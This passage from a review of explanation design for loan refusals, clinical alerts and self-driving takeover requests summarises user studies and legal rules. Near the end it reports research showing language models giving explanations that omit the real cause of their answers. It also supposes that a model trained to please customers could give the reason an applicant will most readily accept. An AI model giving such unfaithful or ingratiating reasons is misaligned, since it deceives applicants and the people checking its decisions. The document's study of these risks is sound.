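| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, rarely wrong | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, often wrong | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Passengers felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific ones that were rarely wrong, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected them to feel safer with vague ones. With only 39 passengers, the study can't rule out a small difference. The one mistake in the rarely wrong explanations was also trivial, since the car only called another car a van. When half of the explanations were wrong, passengers were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides.

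Vagueness also irritated people. After the vague ride, 15% called the explanations unintelligible and 18% complained about their timing, compared with 3% for timing on each of the other rides. One passenger wanted to be told a few metres in advance that the car was going to stop, and whether the light was red or green. But each ride took a different route, so differences in traffic may have caused some of these complaints.

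In both experiments, serious or frequent errors in the explanations reduced trust even when the car drove well. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that anxiety may rise sharply once errors pass a certain rate. Their results place any such threshold between one wrong explanation in 22 and one in two, a range too wide to help an engineer.

### Whether danger changes what passengers want

Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants how much risk of harm each scene involved and how hard it would be to drive in. The harm ratings measure perceived stakes. Because each participant saw several scenes, the ratings also show how a person's reactions changed with the perceived danger.

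More dangerous scenes made people less comfortable and less willing to rely on the car. The published estimates appear to be per point on the harm scale. If so, each extra point lowered comfort by 0.43, confidence in the driving by 0.22, and the share of people who would rely on the car by about 7 percentage points. Harm was not significantly linked to satisfaction with the explanation. Participants seem to have judged the explanation mainly by whether it was right, while danger mainly affected whether they wanted to be in the car.

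Difficulty had the opposite effect, with reliance rising by about 6 percentage points for each extra point on the difficulty rating. People may prefer to drive themselves when a situation is dangerous, but leave it to the car when they doubt their own skill. This distinction is less certain than the estimates suggest, because scenes rated high for harm were usually rated high for difficulty too (*r* = 0.69). The analysis included only 24 scenes, so a few in which the two ratings differed could have strongly influenced the result.

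When the car gave a wrong reason for its action, people's comfort fell by 1.08 points on average, but it fell less in more dangerous scenes. When a car brakes just in time, it may matter less to people whether it has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. The researchers did not find a smaller drop in dangerous scenes when the car also misdescribed its own action.

In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, Kaufman (2025) argues that cars should adapt what they communicate to the driving situation and the passenger. People's reactions in the experiment varied with the situation, but every explanation had the same form, a short statement of an action and a reason. The experiment therefore cannot show that a different form would be better for people in more dangerous situations.

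In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) varied the driving scenario and the explanation. They assigned each of 270 people to watch online videos of a simulated car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw their scenario three times, once with only a status message, once with a factual explanation and once with an emotional explanation that gave the same reason in soothing words.

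On a five-point scale, the factual explanation lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points compared with the bare message, and the emotional one lowered it by 0.34. The difference between the two was not significant, though people felt better after the emotional version. None of these effects varied significantly with the scenario. Neither the explanations nor the scenarios changed how willing people were to use a self-driving car.

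Jin and colleagues found that satisfaction with the explanations was 0.31 points higher for emergency braking than for following another car, and inferred that people want more transparency when the risk is high. But participants did not rate emergency braking as riskier than the other scenarios, so the experiment apparently failed to raise perceived stakes. They were also about as satisfied with the bare status message as with either explanation, so the satisfaction question may have measured something else, such as how well the car handled the manoeuvre. The analysis also treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which makes the difference between scenarios look more certain than it is.

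An older experiment did find that risk and explanation style interact. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reports that, in this earlier experiment, explanations that gave a cause for the car's behaviour produced more trust than simple ones or none when people perceived little risk. One would expect the opposite if people wanted fuller reasons as danger increased. Perhaps they have less attention to spare for reasons when they are worried about a crash.

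A passenger in danger may want simpler information than the reason for the car's actions. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested visual explanations with passengers in vehicles on real roads, using mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the world. The graphics marked what the car had perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. They appeared all the time or only when traffic was risky.

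Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situational awareness without adding to cognitive load, even though it didn't explain why the car behaved as it did. This fits the passengers in the simulator who wanted a sign that the car had detected the pedestrian. A passenger may want that sign before asking the kind of "why" question that Miller studied, and a box drawn around the pedestrian provides it at a glance.

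Kim and colleagues also found that a car could use its estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers are overwhelmed with information. This evidence from real roads supports the practical side of Shen and colleagues' conclusion about near-crashes, but it does not show that people agree about when they need an explanation.

### Seconds to take over

A driver who has to take over must divide attention between the explanation and the road. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It averaged 2.72 seconds in one large analysis they cite, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, the average was only 1.14 seconds, so results from simulators may not carry over to real cars. Some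 drivers take far longer than the average, so a car that allows only the average time would endanger them.

Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point, because they may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues compared experiments in which the recommended time ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, it was six seconds longer than the takeover time, which gave drivers time to steer or brake properly after their first reaction. A three-second explanation would take up half of those six seconds if drivers waited for it to end before acting.

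Bairy and colleagues tried to measure how early a very short message has to come. They had 17 people play a laptop game in which a word such as "Red" told them which coins to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, close to the three seconds their attention model had predicted. Three seconds is at best a rough minimum for a real driver, who has to look up from a phone, understand the traffic and move her hands and feet. It would also be too short for anyone much slower than average.

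Players in the coin game reported moderate mental demand, and those who reported more of it also reported more effort and frustration. These ratings can't show an effect of timing, because every word stayed on the screen for two seconds and was followed by nine seconds of play. Bairy and colleagues nevertheless take them as a sign that timing affects cognitive load. To test that, they would have had to show the word earlier to some players than to others.

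*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a more direct test, with 64 drivers in a simulator of a Level 3 car. The experiment compared a basic interface with one that explained the situation before, during and after the driving task, in both planned and unplanned takeovers. Explanations did not significantly shorten takeover time in either case (*p* = 0.295 for planned and 0.340 for unplanned). But drivers who had them took over more smoothly, with 58% less variation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed.

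Explanations may still affect takeover time, even though the experiment found no significant difference. If half of the drivers used each interface, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A faster takeover is also not necessarily better, since drivers under severe time pressure often take over quickly and then drive badly, according to Liang and colleagues. Drivers who already know why they need to take over may react no sooner but make fewer corrections once they have the wheel.

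The explanatory interface also raised trust and perceived safety by more than 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. According to the study's summary, explanations may have helped by "calibrating appropriate trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the car is. Higher trust alone is not evidence of this, because drivers may trust the car too much and, in a Level 3 car, look up from their phones too late. A test would need to include a car that sometimes fails and check whether drivers trust it less when it is about to fail.

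More information can make driving safer even when drivers like it less. Avetisyan and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which a car suddenly braked for an obstacle. Drivers responded most safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but this also produced the highest cognitive load. Kaufman and colleagues report that drivers in the same experiment preferred to hear only the reason. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing performed worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. As with counterfactuals for people playing loan officers, the most helpful explanation was not the easiest to take in.

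Avetisyan and colleagues varied the amount of information in more detail. They recruited 340 licensed drivers online and showed each of them six simulated videos of a self-driving car doing something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly. One group received no explanation. The others received one of three levels, as text alone or as text with a synthetic voice. When a pedestrian ran towards the road, the levels added information as follows:

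- perception: "Running pedestrian detected"
- comprehension: the pedestrian intends to cross the street
- projection: there is a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian

Participants trusted the car most when they received comprehension-level explanations. They also reported a higher cognitive load with these explanations than with perception-level explanations or none. Both effects were small. The level of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in load.

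Participants given projection-level explanations reported about as much load as those given no explanation, even though the projection level contained everything in the comprehension level and more. The amount of text therefore cannot explain the higher load at the comprehension level. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people at that level were actively interpreting the situation, which would make the extra load germane.

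The videos paused for questions about what was happening and what might happen next, and participants' answers offer a check on whether the extra effort at the comprehension level built understanding. If it did, those participants should have scored higher than people who learned only that the car had detected a pedestrian. People with any explanation answered more questions correctly than people without one, but the three levels of explanation did not differ significantly. Participants at the comprehension level trusted the car more without measurably understanding the situation better. The researchers measured load only once, after all six videos, so they could not tell which moments had been demanding.

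Adding a voice made people more satisfied with the longest explanation but not with the shorter ones. A voice could be more useful to a driver looking at her phone, but these participants only watched. No one took over the car, and the scenes involved only low to moderate risk. The results are therefore better evidence of which messages inspire confidence than of which would help a driver avoid a collision.

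A car could also wait until the danger has passed to give the full reason. In another experiment that Avetisyan and colleagues describe, drivers who learned the cause of a takeover request only afterwards understood the system better and did not trust it less. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (2025) reports on cars that override the driver by blocking her controls or taking them away in immediate danger. In a simulator, 46 people read one of three kinds of text message after such interventions, and the wording affected how they behaved and how they judged the car's actions. By then they no longer had to decide within seconds, so they would have had time to read even a complete explanation.

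## Designing explanations for lending, clinics and vehicles

The law already determines some of what a bank, a hospital's software or a car tells people, which limits the designer's choices. Lending rules give rights to the person a decision is about, while rules on clinical software and automated driving mainly concern the person who has to act.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give refused applicants a right to reasons. As Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains, the lender must give specific reasons, include the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors it considered. According to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, a lender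 cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. But it doesn't have to explain why a factor matters for credit. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator, applied these rules to AI in 2023. ABA Banking Journal (2023) quotes its warning that lenders break the law if they pick the closest reasons from a sample checklist that do not reflect the real ones. Lenders must give the real reasons even if applicants find them surprising or upsetting. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes summarised in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination, not the reasons lenders must give for a refusal. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports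 that the CFPB repeated its position on AI in May 2026.

The leading European Union case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). If the company considers some of this a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the two sides' interests. The Court also held that a mathematical formula is not enough, and suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the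 result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

That ruling is about automated decisions, but *Article 86* of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output, such as a loan officer's refusal. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit assessment of individuals counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. But Article 86 applies only to listed sensitive uses, so it doesn't cover a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

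Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 but left the date for Article 86 unchanged. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on the right. The regulation also exempts systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its old scoring system may therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86, though data protection law may still require one.

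US rules on clinical software intend explanations for clinicians and give patients no right to one. Some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, logic and underlying data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

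The main international rule for drivers is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves and let the driver look away. A request for the driver to take over must include a picture of hands on the steering control and a sound or vibration, and it must intensify within four seconds. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency stop on its own. The carmaker may add explanatory text, but the regulation doesn't require the car to give a reason.

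### A refusal letter

The woman who asked for $25,000 to repair her roof can serve as an example again. In the earlier SHAP illustration, her credit score counted most against her, followed by her debts and the size of the loan. A letter to her might read:

> We have refused your application for $25,000. The main reasons, in order of importance, are your credit score of 590, your debts of $18,000 and the size of the loan. We would have approved $25,000 if your credit score had been 640 or more, or $12,000 with your current score. An AI system recommended the refusal and a loan officer made the decision. You can see every factor we used, and correct any mistakes, on the next page.

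The letter names only these three of the five factors, mainly because of the law, since the evidence on length is mixed. Participants in the survey of six decisions felt they understood complete explanations best. In the experiments by Ramon and colleagues, people had a clear preference for six factors over three for a refused mortgage, but not for a refused laptop loan. No one has tested explanation length for a $25,000 loan.

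The letter compares the applicant with herself because people in the survey favoured counterfactuals for the refused loan. They also liked the contrast with another applicant, but that would require using another customer's file, and third parties' personal data was one of the issues in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A counterfactual alone would not satisfy Regulation B. The bank would have lent her $12,000, but the size of the loan was only the third most important reason for the refusal, so a letter that mentioned only the smaller loan would omit the two main reasons.

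The letter gives two targets because Choudhury and colleagues found that people seldom considered more than one of two suggested changes acceptable. The applicant may be unable to raise her credit score soon but able to repair half the roof. The letter does not advise her to earn more because participants in Singh and colleagues' study found such advice condescending. The bank could put practical advice behind a link for applicants who want it.

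The bank should also say how long the targets remain valid. If it replaces its scoring system, an applicant who has spent months working towards a score of 640 may find that 640 is no longer enough. No study in this literature tested an expiry date. The findings also don't show when the letter should arrive, though Regulation B normally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application.

The full list of factors is on the next page mainly so that the applicant can look for errors, because she is the person most likely to notice that a debt belongs to someone else. This is a sensible precaution, but none of the loan experiments tested whether real applicants would find such mistakes.

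### The loan officer's screen

The loan officer needs to judge whether the AI is right, so the officer's screen for the same case should make it easy to find reasons to doubt the AI. It first shows only the application, and the officer records a provisional decision. It then shows the AI's recommendation to refuse the loan, next to three altered versions of the application that the AI would have approved.

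| | Applicant | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 590 | **640** | 590 | **625** |
| Loan | $25,000 | $25,000 | **$12,000** | $25,000 |
| Months in job | 8 | 8 | 8 | **24** |
| Debts | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Income | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The case for this table comes from Cau and Spano's experiment, in which counterfactuals seem to have helped participants catch the AI's mistakes, even though participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than bar charts. This evidence is suggestive at best, and the participants were not loan officers. A bar chart is available on request.

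The table should not be optional, because many participants in Chan's first experiment chose not to see the explanation, especially those with a financial interest in repayment.

Suppose the officer knows that the applicant has done the same work for ten years and changed employer only because her old one closed. When he enters this in the file, Version C could prompt him to consider whether it makes the AI's concern about her eight months in the job irrelevant. Similar guidance made people value the explanation more in Chan's second experiment, but whether such a prompt would improve lending decisions is unknown.

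The screen shows the AI's confidence only when it is low, because high stated confidence encouraged overreliance in Cau and Spano's experiment and low confidence made clinicians in the breast-cancer study more cautious. Nobody has tested showing only low confidence, and officers might learn to read a missing warning as a sign of high confidence.

### A warning on the ward

For a clinical alert, take a system that warns nurses and doctors when a patient may deteriorate within eight hours:

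> The risk of deterioration in the next 8 hours is high. Breathing rate is 28, up from 18 this morning. Oxygen saturation is 90%, down from 96%. Please recheck both.

The alert gives two measurements because most clinicians in the study by Brown and colleagues preferred a feature-based explanation that showed only the most important features. A tree could present the same evidence, and general practitioners found trees less tiring than highlighted text, but the difference probably matters little in a message this short.

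Each reading appears next to the patient's own earlier one. The survey found that delayed drivers liked a contrast with their own past, which is the closest support for this comparison but weak evidence for a hospital. A counterfactual could be as misleading here as in heart failure.

Asking the nurse to recheck the readings gives her an option besides believing or ignoring the alert. If a loose sensor caused the low oxygen reading, she will find out at the bedside. This fits the theory that people check advice when checking is easy, but no clinical experiment in this literature tested such a request.

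Clinicians can open a bar chart of all the measurements, which is usually the explanation style they like best. The interviews by Rahman and colleagues suggest that clinicians need more explanation when they are junior or the case is complicated, so a ward could set the chart to open automatically for trainees and leave it out when the right response is obvious.

Timing is harder to choose because an earlier alert leaves more time to read and recheck it but will probably be false more often. None of the studies of explanations shows how early an alert should come. Under the FDA's position, the maker of an alert that calls for immediate action cannot avoid device regulation by explaining it well.

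### A request to take the wheel

When a car reaches roadworks it cannot handle, it shows the picture that the UN regulation prescribes and says:

> Take over. Roadworks ahead.

Those four words take less than two seconds to say, which leaves most of the six seconds that experimenters typically allow beyond a driver's first reaction. The message includes both an instruction and a reason because drivers in the 2015 experiment described by Avetisyan and colleagues responded most safely when they heard both. The instruction comes first so that the driver can start moving before the sentence ends, although no study in this literature compared the two orders.

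The message includes no comparison because a counterfactual such as "I could have continued if the lane markings had been visible" would take up time without helping the driver steer.

A car with a programmed route could notify the driver of the roadworks two kilometres in advance, which is one minute at 120 kilometres an hour. The message should be a notice rather than a takeover request, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The best distance for the notice is unknown.

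A car's message must be correct about what is ahead. If the system cannot distinguish a van from a barrier, the message should read "obstacle", because passengers in the Oxford simulator felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were rarely wrong. Details can wait until the car is parked, since drivers who learned the cause of a takeover request only afterwards did not trust the system less.

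### Fitting explanations to people

The four designs differ mainly because their readers have different jobs. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its framework for designers, separating "operators", such as doctors and bankers, who use an AI system's output to make decisions, from "subjects", such as patients and customers, whom those decisions affect. Operators know their field and subjects typically don't, but neither group usually knows much about AI. The paper still recommends counterfactuals for both groups, because they show a clear link between inputs and outcomes. Counterfactuals suit loan applicants and perhaps loan officers, but clinicians tended to prefer feature-based explanations.

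In an older paper, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked AI experts and online workers which qualities an explanation needs for different purposes. They point out that completeness can conflict with compactness, and suggest that a layperson may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. But a bank cannot make that trade in a refusal letter, because the law requires accurate reasons. It can leave out minor factors but cannot replace a complicated reason with a simpler, untrue one.

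Some researchers would go further and fit explanations to individuals. The strongest evidence for this is the study in which people chose the change that matched their own weights 80% of the time. But learning those weights took an hour-long interview, and few loan applicants would agree to that for a letter. A bank could offer several targets and let the applicant choose, which gets much of the benefit for almost no effort. Fitting an explanation to a job takes even less effort from the reader, because the software already has the reader's role, such as nurse or patient.

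Explanations are also hard to tailor to individuals because people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In the study of sonographers, neither age, experience nor attitude to AI predicted who would become more accurate with explanations. Software that gave each sonographer the style she liked might make her more confident without improving her accuracy.

### Letting readers choose the detail

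A layered explanation gives everyone a short version and lets readers open more detail. Readers have to decide whether to open each layer before they know what it contains, so layering may not fully resolve the conflict between short and complete explanations.

Many people don't read the explanations they are already given. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this last step. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in some explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

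These participants were not simply careless. Their final answers were right 72% of the time, and those who answered within two seconds did at least as well as those who took longer. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant's first answer matched the AI's, so they had little reason to read on. They seem to have read explanations when they expected to learn something from them.

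Layering therefore addresses the objection about effort, because only interested readers spend effort on the extra detail. This works for an applicant who knows she wants to check her file, but less well for a loan officer who sees no reason to doubt a wrong recommendation. A designer should keep whatever might reveal a mistake on the first screen and use the deeper layers for background.

### Committing before seeing the AI's answer

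Of the proposals, making people answer first has the most direct evidence that it reduces overreliance. Spillner and colleagues review three earlier tests. In a 2021 study, a group of designs that force people to think, including answering first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Answering first improved the decisions of people working with an AI system in a 2019 study, and in a 2022 study it made people less likely to agree with the AI.

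Spillner and colleagues' data suggest why answering before seeing the AI's answer might work. Participants spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one, so they focused on the cases where it disagreed. The weakness is that a loan officer who makes the same mistake as the AI will see agreement and move on. Everyone in this analysis answered first, so it cannot show whether doing so improved their decisions. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so copying it would have worked about as well.

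Critics can object that answering first takes time in every case to prevent errors in a few. A loan officer who spends an extra 30 seconds on each of 60 applications a day loses half an hour. Tired officers also added less value in the study of small-business lending, so the extra step might, by tiring officers, cause some of the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

The officer should be forming a view of the application anyway, and if she is, recording it takes only a click. If it takes much longer, she was probably relying on the AI before, and the requirement is meant to make her assess the application herself. A bank could also limit the requirement to large loans and a random sample of small ones.

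A more serious problem is that people may stick to their first answer even when the AI's is better. The sonographers were much less accurate than the AI at estimating fetal age, so making them less willing to follow it would probably have done harm. Committing to an answer first makes most sense where people are about as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes. It does not suit takeover requests, because the driver must act before there is time to form a view.

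### Testing a design by its effect on decisions

Most choices in these designs rest on what people liked, found easy or believed they understood. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. The researcher first defines the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is right, and the value of each result. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and not ordering one is worth 0.5.

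The framework then defines three measures of gain. The *theoretic value* is the difference between the best score anyone could get using all the information in each case and the best score they could get knowing only how common the disease is. Guo and colleagues used hospital data to estimate this value for the biopsy example at about 0.12, or a quarter of the second score. The *human-complementary value* is the part of this gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. The *behavioural value* is how much better people actually decide with the explanation than without it, which researchers measure by randomly choosing who gets it.

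Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who has the whole file and knows how everything in it relates to the outcome, because the software computes the explanation from that file and its own output. Explanations can therefore help only people who see less of the file than the AI does or who fail to use all the information they have.

Suppose a bank tests two designs for the loan officer's screen on 100 past applications whose outcomes it knows. Sixty applicants repaid and 40 defaulted. Officers would be right 60 times if they granted every loan and 80 times if they made the best possible use of the files, so the theoretic value is 20 more right decisions. Officers who see only the AI's recommendation get 70 right, which leaves 10 to gain. Each repaid loan earns the bank $3,000 and each default costs it $6,000.

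| | Good loans granted (of 60) | Bad loans granted (of 40) | Right decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45 | 15 | 70 | $45,000 |
| Design A | 47 | 13 | 74 | $63,000 |
| Design B | 55 | 21 | 74 | $39,000 |

Both designs lead to four more right decisions, or 40% of the possible gain. But design A earns the bank $18,000 more than no explanation, while design B loses it $6,000. Applicants who would repay might prefer design B, because it wrongly refuses only five of them, compared with 13 under design A. The value assigned to each mistake reflects the stakes, which differ between the bank and its applicants.

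The real test would have to be much larger. The bank would need about 2,000 decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 74%, and more if each officer made many of the decisions.

Calculating the possible gain from explanations first can save researchers from a pointless experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an older study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already worked out, and they changed accuracy by two percentage points at most. In another study, people were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points.

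But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. The highlights may have helped mostly by making people read more closely, or in some other way unrelated to the AI's reasons. A test of the loan officer's screen should include a third group that sees a table of altered applicants unrelated to how the AI works. If those officers improve just as much, the content of the counterfactuals does not explain the improvement.

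The framework is harder to apply to the other three designs. It requires a known right answer, and nobody knows the correct drug dose for many patients with sepsis. In a takeover, the right action may always be to take the wheel, so the test would have to measure how well the driver steers. For the refusal letter, the decision is what the applicant does next, so a bank would have to follow applicants for months to see who corrected an error or received a loan.

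### When a language model writes the explanation

Researchers wrote most of the explanations in these studies by hand or from fixed templates. A bank can now have a language model write each letter and answer the applicant's questions about it. Findings about length and comparison will probably apply to these letters too, since a counterfactual serves the same purpose whether a person or a model writes it. The findings about catching mistakes are less likely to apply, because they depend on the error being visible in the explanation. In the maze experiment, for example, the highlighted route went through a wall when the AI was wrong. A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and lay people in the dermatology experiments trusted such explanations whether or not the diagnosis was right.

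How much a reader can rely on a refusal letter depends on what the language model did. If a separate scoring system recommended the refusal and the language model only put that system's figures into sentences, the bank can check every figure in the letter against the scoring record. If the language model recommended the refusal itself, its explanation is more generated text and may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

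A lender that sends out such an explanation risks breaking Regulation B in the same way as one that picks the closest reason from a checklist. Counterfactuals have an advantage because the bank can test them by changing the credit score to 640, running the system again and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A language model's answer may vary between runs, so the bank would need to repeat the test several times. The bank has no equally simple test for a claim that the credit score was the most important reason.

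Language models also make it easier to tailor explanations to individuals, which weakens the objection that tailoring takes too much effort but creates a new danger. Comments in the survey of six decisions suggested that people like a short explanation when it names a factor they already believed mattered. A language model that has chatted with an applicant may be able to predict which reason she will accept most readily, and training it to satisfy customers could lead it to give that reason whether or not it is the main one.

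Answering questions is a more promising use of language models. A nurse could ask whether the system's output took account of this morning's change of medication, which a fixed bar chart cannot show. A language model could answer if it has access to the patient's record and the software shows the relevant entry next to the answer. When a driver has to take over from an automated vehicle, there is no time for questions, and a fixed phrase that engineers have tested is safer than a newly generated sentence each time.

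A bank that wants to use such letters could first test them on refusals it knows to be wrong, such as ones where it has deliberately mixed up two files. It would give some readers the template and others the language model's version, then count how many in each group noticed the error. If readers rated the language model's letters as clearer but were less likely to notice the error in them, the template would be the better letter.
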